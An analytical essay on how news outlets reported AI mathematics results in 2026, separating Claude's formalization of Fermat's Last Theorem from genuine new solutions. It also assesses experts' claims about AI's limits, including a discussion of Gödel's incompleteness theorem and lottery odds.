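Expert praise would not have helped readers tell a formalization from a new discovery. In July, Buzzard told Fortune "It is a big day" about a new mathematical discovery. Someone who saw only that remark and his use of the word "extraordinary" in September could not have known that the September remark was not about new mathematics.

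OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result on 8 September, after Nikitas and Spencer had published, so it did not influence their headlines. It could have influenced Zazoom's summary of 9 September and Kowal's headline of 12 September. Kowal's article links to another story on the same site about a computer solving one of the greatest problems in mathematics, which is probably about Navier–Stokes. With both stories on the site in the same month, an editor could easily have given the Fermat story a headline that suited the other one.

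On 14 September, Hosni (2026) discussed both announcements in *I matematici artificiali sono arrivati, li aspettavamo da un secolo*, for the Italian site Scienza in rete, and kept formalization and solution distinct. Hosni writes that together the announcements gave the impression that the future of mathematics had arrived all at once. But he calls the Fermat result a "formalization" and the Navier–Stokes result a "solution", and he reserves the verb "solved" for what Wiles did in the 1990s.

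By late November, writers often described AI as "solving" mathematical problems, and were usually right. The title of Il Post's *Cosa cambia se i grandi problemi matematici li risolve l’AI* (2026) means "What changes if AI solves the great mathematical problems". BBC News Mundo was more careful, though its story was about a problem that had been open. Its headline, republished in Acento's *Un empleado de Anthropic dice haber usado la IA*, attributes the solution to an Anthropic employee who "says" he used AI to find it. Decrypt had shown no such caution about Fermat's Last Theorem, although its claim of a solution was false.

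Readers who trusted Decrypt were wrong about Fermat's Last Theorem and about who deserved the credit. They also drew the broader conclusion that AI could solve famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. That was correct within days of Anthropic's announcement, but the formalization was not evidence for it.

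## What Lynne Steuerle Schofield told RIA Novosti

Lynne Steuerle Schofield chairs the department of mathematics and statistics at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, quoted her on AI more than once around the time of Claude's proof. One of its articles gives her views on AI and mathematics, but none of the remarks it quotes mentions Fermat's Last Theorem. A reader could easily take them for a verdict on the formalization because the article ends with a paragraph about the theorem.

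On 7 September, three days after Anthropic's announcement, RIA Novosti published an item with a stronger claim in its headline: "Нейросети не смогут выучить всю математику, считает ученый" ("Neural networks will not be able to learn all of mathematics, a scientist believes"). The headline doesn't name the scientist, give a reason or mention Fermat. The scientist could plausibly be Schofield, because RIA's article about her, published ten days later, links to the item. But RIA's articles also link to items about other people, so the link doesn't show that the claim is hers. There is also no evidence that the scientist was reacting to Claude's proof.

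### Before Anthropic's announcement

RIA published Schofield's views on AI on 3 September, the day before the Fermat news. She said that AI can strengthen the skills of people who are already experts, for example by speeding up parts of their work and finding information, but she did not expect it to help beginners in the same way. She planned to tell students in introductory college courses that they could not use AI and had to learn the basics first. More advanced students could then learn to use it to improve their skills.

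She also said that there was still little research on AI in education, and that one of the main questions was how AI's effect depends on the stage a student has reached. The article mentions a ban on AI in New York City's schools for pupils up to the eighth grade. It also repeats her earlier remark to RIA that using neural networks early on hinders people's ability to absorb and evaluate information.

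On 5 September RIA published a similar item about another American academic, Professor Cortina, who said that neural networks would not replace teachers working with a class in person. In April it had run the headline "An expert explained what AI cannot help with", and in May a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences explained why AI would never be conscious. So months before Claude's run, RIA already had a habit of asking experts what AI cannot do, and the 7 September headline fits that habit. The Fermat news may still have prompted it, but the date alone is weak evidence of that.

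### Lottery tickets and solved problems

The article that mentions both Schofield and Fermat appeared on 17 September and is about the lottery. Several winners in the United States had said that a neural network suggested their numbers, and RIA asked Schofield whether AI could predict a winning ticket. She said it could not, and RIA paraphrased her as saying that a neural network has only existing knowledge and cannot take various factors into account by itself.

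A simpler reason, unrelated to AI, is that past results of a fair draw contain no information about the next one. If players pick 6 numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible tickets, and one chosen by a chatbot is as likely to win as any other. Some chatbot users will still win. If people buy a million tickets with AI-suggested numbers for each of 100 draws, they should expect about seven jackpots in total.

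In the same conversation, Schofield said that AI gives decent answers to solved mathematical problems because it uses information from academic journals and other sources. She doubted that its calculations would always be correct, and said there may be questions that people don't know they need to ask, so AI will not solve them. RIA presents this last point as a comment on predicting the future. She presumably spoke in English, so her remarks would have been translated into Russian and back, and her wording may have been different.

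RIA wrote the paragraph on Fermat in its own voice. It first says that a neural network "решила" (solved) one of the oldest mathematical problems, the same mistake Decrypt made in its headline. It then credits Wiles with the proof and correctly reports that Claude checked and formalized it. It adds that Imperial College London confirmed the computer check, presumably referring to Buzzard's test. An AI-generated summary at the top of the article doesn't mention Fermat.

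Schofield's remark about solved problems fits Fermat's Last Theorem quite well, since Claude worked from a published proof. But it makes the job sound easier than it was, because the published proof didn't include the formal definitions that Buzzard had thought were beyond AI.

She did not say that AI can answer only solved problems, though a reader might infer it. That claim would have been wrong by 17 September, because OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution nine days earlier. RIA had mentioned the solution on 12 September in its report on the Fields medallists' declaration. The agency illustrated her remark with the Fermat result, which fits it. The Navier–Stokes result would have raised the question of what she thought about open problems.

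### What logic rules out

Whether the headline of 7 September is true doesn't depend on who made the claim or why. Taken literally, it is true but not very interesting, because there are infinitely many theorems, starting with 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and no person or machine will ever learn them all.

A mathematician might instead think of Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. The theorem depends on an exact definition of proof, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits to David Hilbert. A proof is a list of formal statements. Each is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A statement is provable if some such list ends with it.

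Gödel found a way to code statements and proofs as whole numbers, so that a statement about numbers can also be about proofs. For any formal system that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a computer program could list, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "this system does not prove G". Suppose that the system proves only true statements. Then:

1. If the system proved G, G would be false, because G means that it does not. The system proves nothing false, so it does not prove G.
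2. G is therefore true, since that is exactly what it means.
3. The opposite of G is false, so the system does not prove that either.

Adding G to the axioms doesn't help for long, because the larger system has an unprovable statement of its own.

Lean with its three standard axioms is a system of this kind. If it is free of contradictions, there are statements it can neither prove nor refute, and its kernel would reject any attempted proof of such a statement, whether an AI or a person wrote it. FLT is not one of these statements, since Lean has accepted a proof of it.

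Some thinkers, notably the philosopher John Lucas and later the physicist Roger Penrose, have argued that Gödel's theorem separates people from machines, because a person can see that G is true even though the system cannot prove it. But the person sees this only by assuming that the system proves nothing false. An AI can make the same assumption and follow the same three steps. It can also adopt new axioms, as mathematicians sometimes do. So the theorem limits what any fixed set of axioms can prove, but it gives no reason to expect less of AI than of people.

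### What AI could not yet do

If the claim is instead about ability, it needs a date. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), an essay published in August on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It acknowledged that OpenAI's model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May, and mentioned Claude's failed attempt on the Riemann hypothesis.

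In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. OpenAI's October papers and its proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture had come in between. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates the change to about the middle of May, when it became clear that AI could solve some of the hardest problems. If so, it was already risky by September to say "AI cannot do this yet" about any particular problem.

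At the beginning of December, neither AI nor mathematicians had solved the full Hodge conjecture or P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. These problems are therefore poor evidence that AI is weaker than people.

Better evidence would be mathematics that people can do and AI cannot. Until August, writing formal definitions for modern number theory looked like an example. Since Claude's run, people have at most a much narrower advantage, in writing definitions that others can reuse.

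The headline is also a forecast about what neural networks will not be able to do. No list of successes could refute it, because there will always be some mathematics that AI has not learned. A forecast that named a problem and a date would have been more useful. Buzzard's forecast from April named both, though it turned out to be wrong.

### Boris Kashin on new ideas

Boris Kashin, a mathematician and member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, made the more specific claim that AI cannot find new ideas in mathematics by itself, the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty reported on 15 September. Neither the article's headline, which is about whether AI can replace mathematicians, nor the summary beneath it mentions Fermat, so his remark, like Schofield's, is not clearly a reaction to Claude's proof.

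FLT would have been a convenient example for him, since Buzzard saw no new ideas in the formalization. But the run was meant to formalize an existing proof, so it is a poor test of whether AI can find new ideas.

The unit distance conjecture is a better test. Mathematicians had worked on it for 80 years without disproving it, so the disproof must have contained something they had missed. The disproof came four months before Kashin's remark, and the Navier–Stokes result came a week before it. After the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, his claim can be true only if it depends on the words "by itself".

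Yuri Silaev, who heads a laboratory for trusted AI at RTU MIREA, a technical university in Moscow, told the Moscow city news agency that the Riemann proof came from a professional mathematician and AI working together. He thought it was too early to say that AI makes discoveries that are in principle beyond people. Press reports divided the credit differently. The headline of Euronews' *ИИ Claude помог доказать гипотезу Римана и взволновал мир науки* (2026) says that Claude "helped" prove the hypothesis, while the outlet's English edition says AI cracked it.

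Working with others does not normally count against a mathematician's originality. Wiles built on earlier work and needed Taylor's help, yet nobody doubts that he had new ideas. The same standard should apply to an AI system. To support his view, Kashin would need evidence that people supplied the decisive ideas in these proofs and the AI only worked out the details, not just that a mathematician took part.

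### Understanding and choosing questions

Valery Kozlov, who holds a senior post in the mathematics division of the Russian Academy of Sciences, came close to suggesting that AI may be able to prove theorems but lack the understanding or judgement that mathematics also requires. He told Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, on 4 December that mathematicians consider a problem solved when a published article states the result, proves it and explains the main ideas, including which are new. For the Riemann hypothesis, he saw an enormous text, which might be an article, a book or a set of volumes. He more or less believed the reports that special programs had checked it, but said people still had to make sense of it.

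By Kozlov's standard, FLT has been solved since 1995, and Claude's 13 million lines don't change that. The Riemann hypothesis has been proved but, by the same standard, not yet fully solved. This is a reasonable use of "solved", though stricter than most people's.

Vesti introduces the interview by saying that AI has trouble explaining proofs, but the remarks it quotes are about the work that mathematicians still have to do. Silaev likewise warned that AI might make discoveries faster than people can take them in. The *Financial Times* report on the same problem became more dramatic in Russian. RT на русском's short summary, *FT* (2026), says researchers are "not always" able to understand AI's proofs, while ИноСМИ says in its headline that nobody understands how the neural networks did it.

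An AI system might understand a proof that people don't, and might be able to explain it if asked. For FLT, the Hacker News user fspeech was already getting readable tutorials from AI agents, with the formal proof as their outline. A fair test would be to ask an AI system to explain its own new proof and see whether specialists could then use the ideas elsewhere.

Judgement is harder to test. Schofield's remark about questions that people don't know they need to ask is relevant here, although she was talking about predicting the future. Claude's agents did pose questions of a kind when they wrote tens of thousands of intermediate statements that nobody had asked for and decided which to prove first, but people had set the goal. In the other famous results, too, AI answered questions that Erdős, Riemann and others had asked long before.

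That doesn't show that AI is unable to find important new questions. AI companies choose famous problems because everyone already agrees that they matter, and solving one gets attention. A new question from an AI system would have no reputation, and mathematicians might take years to decide whether it was worth asking.
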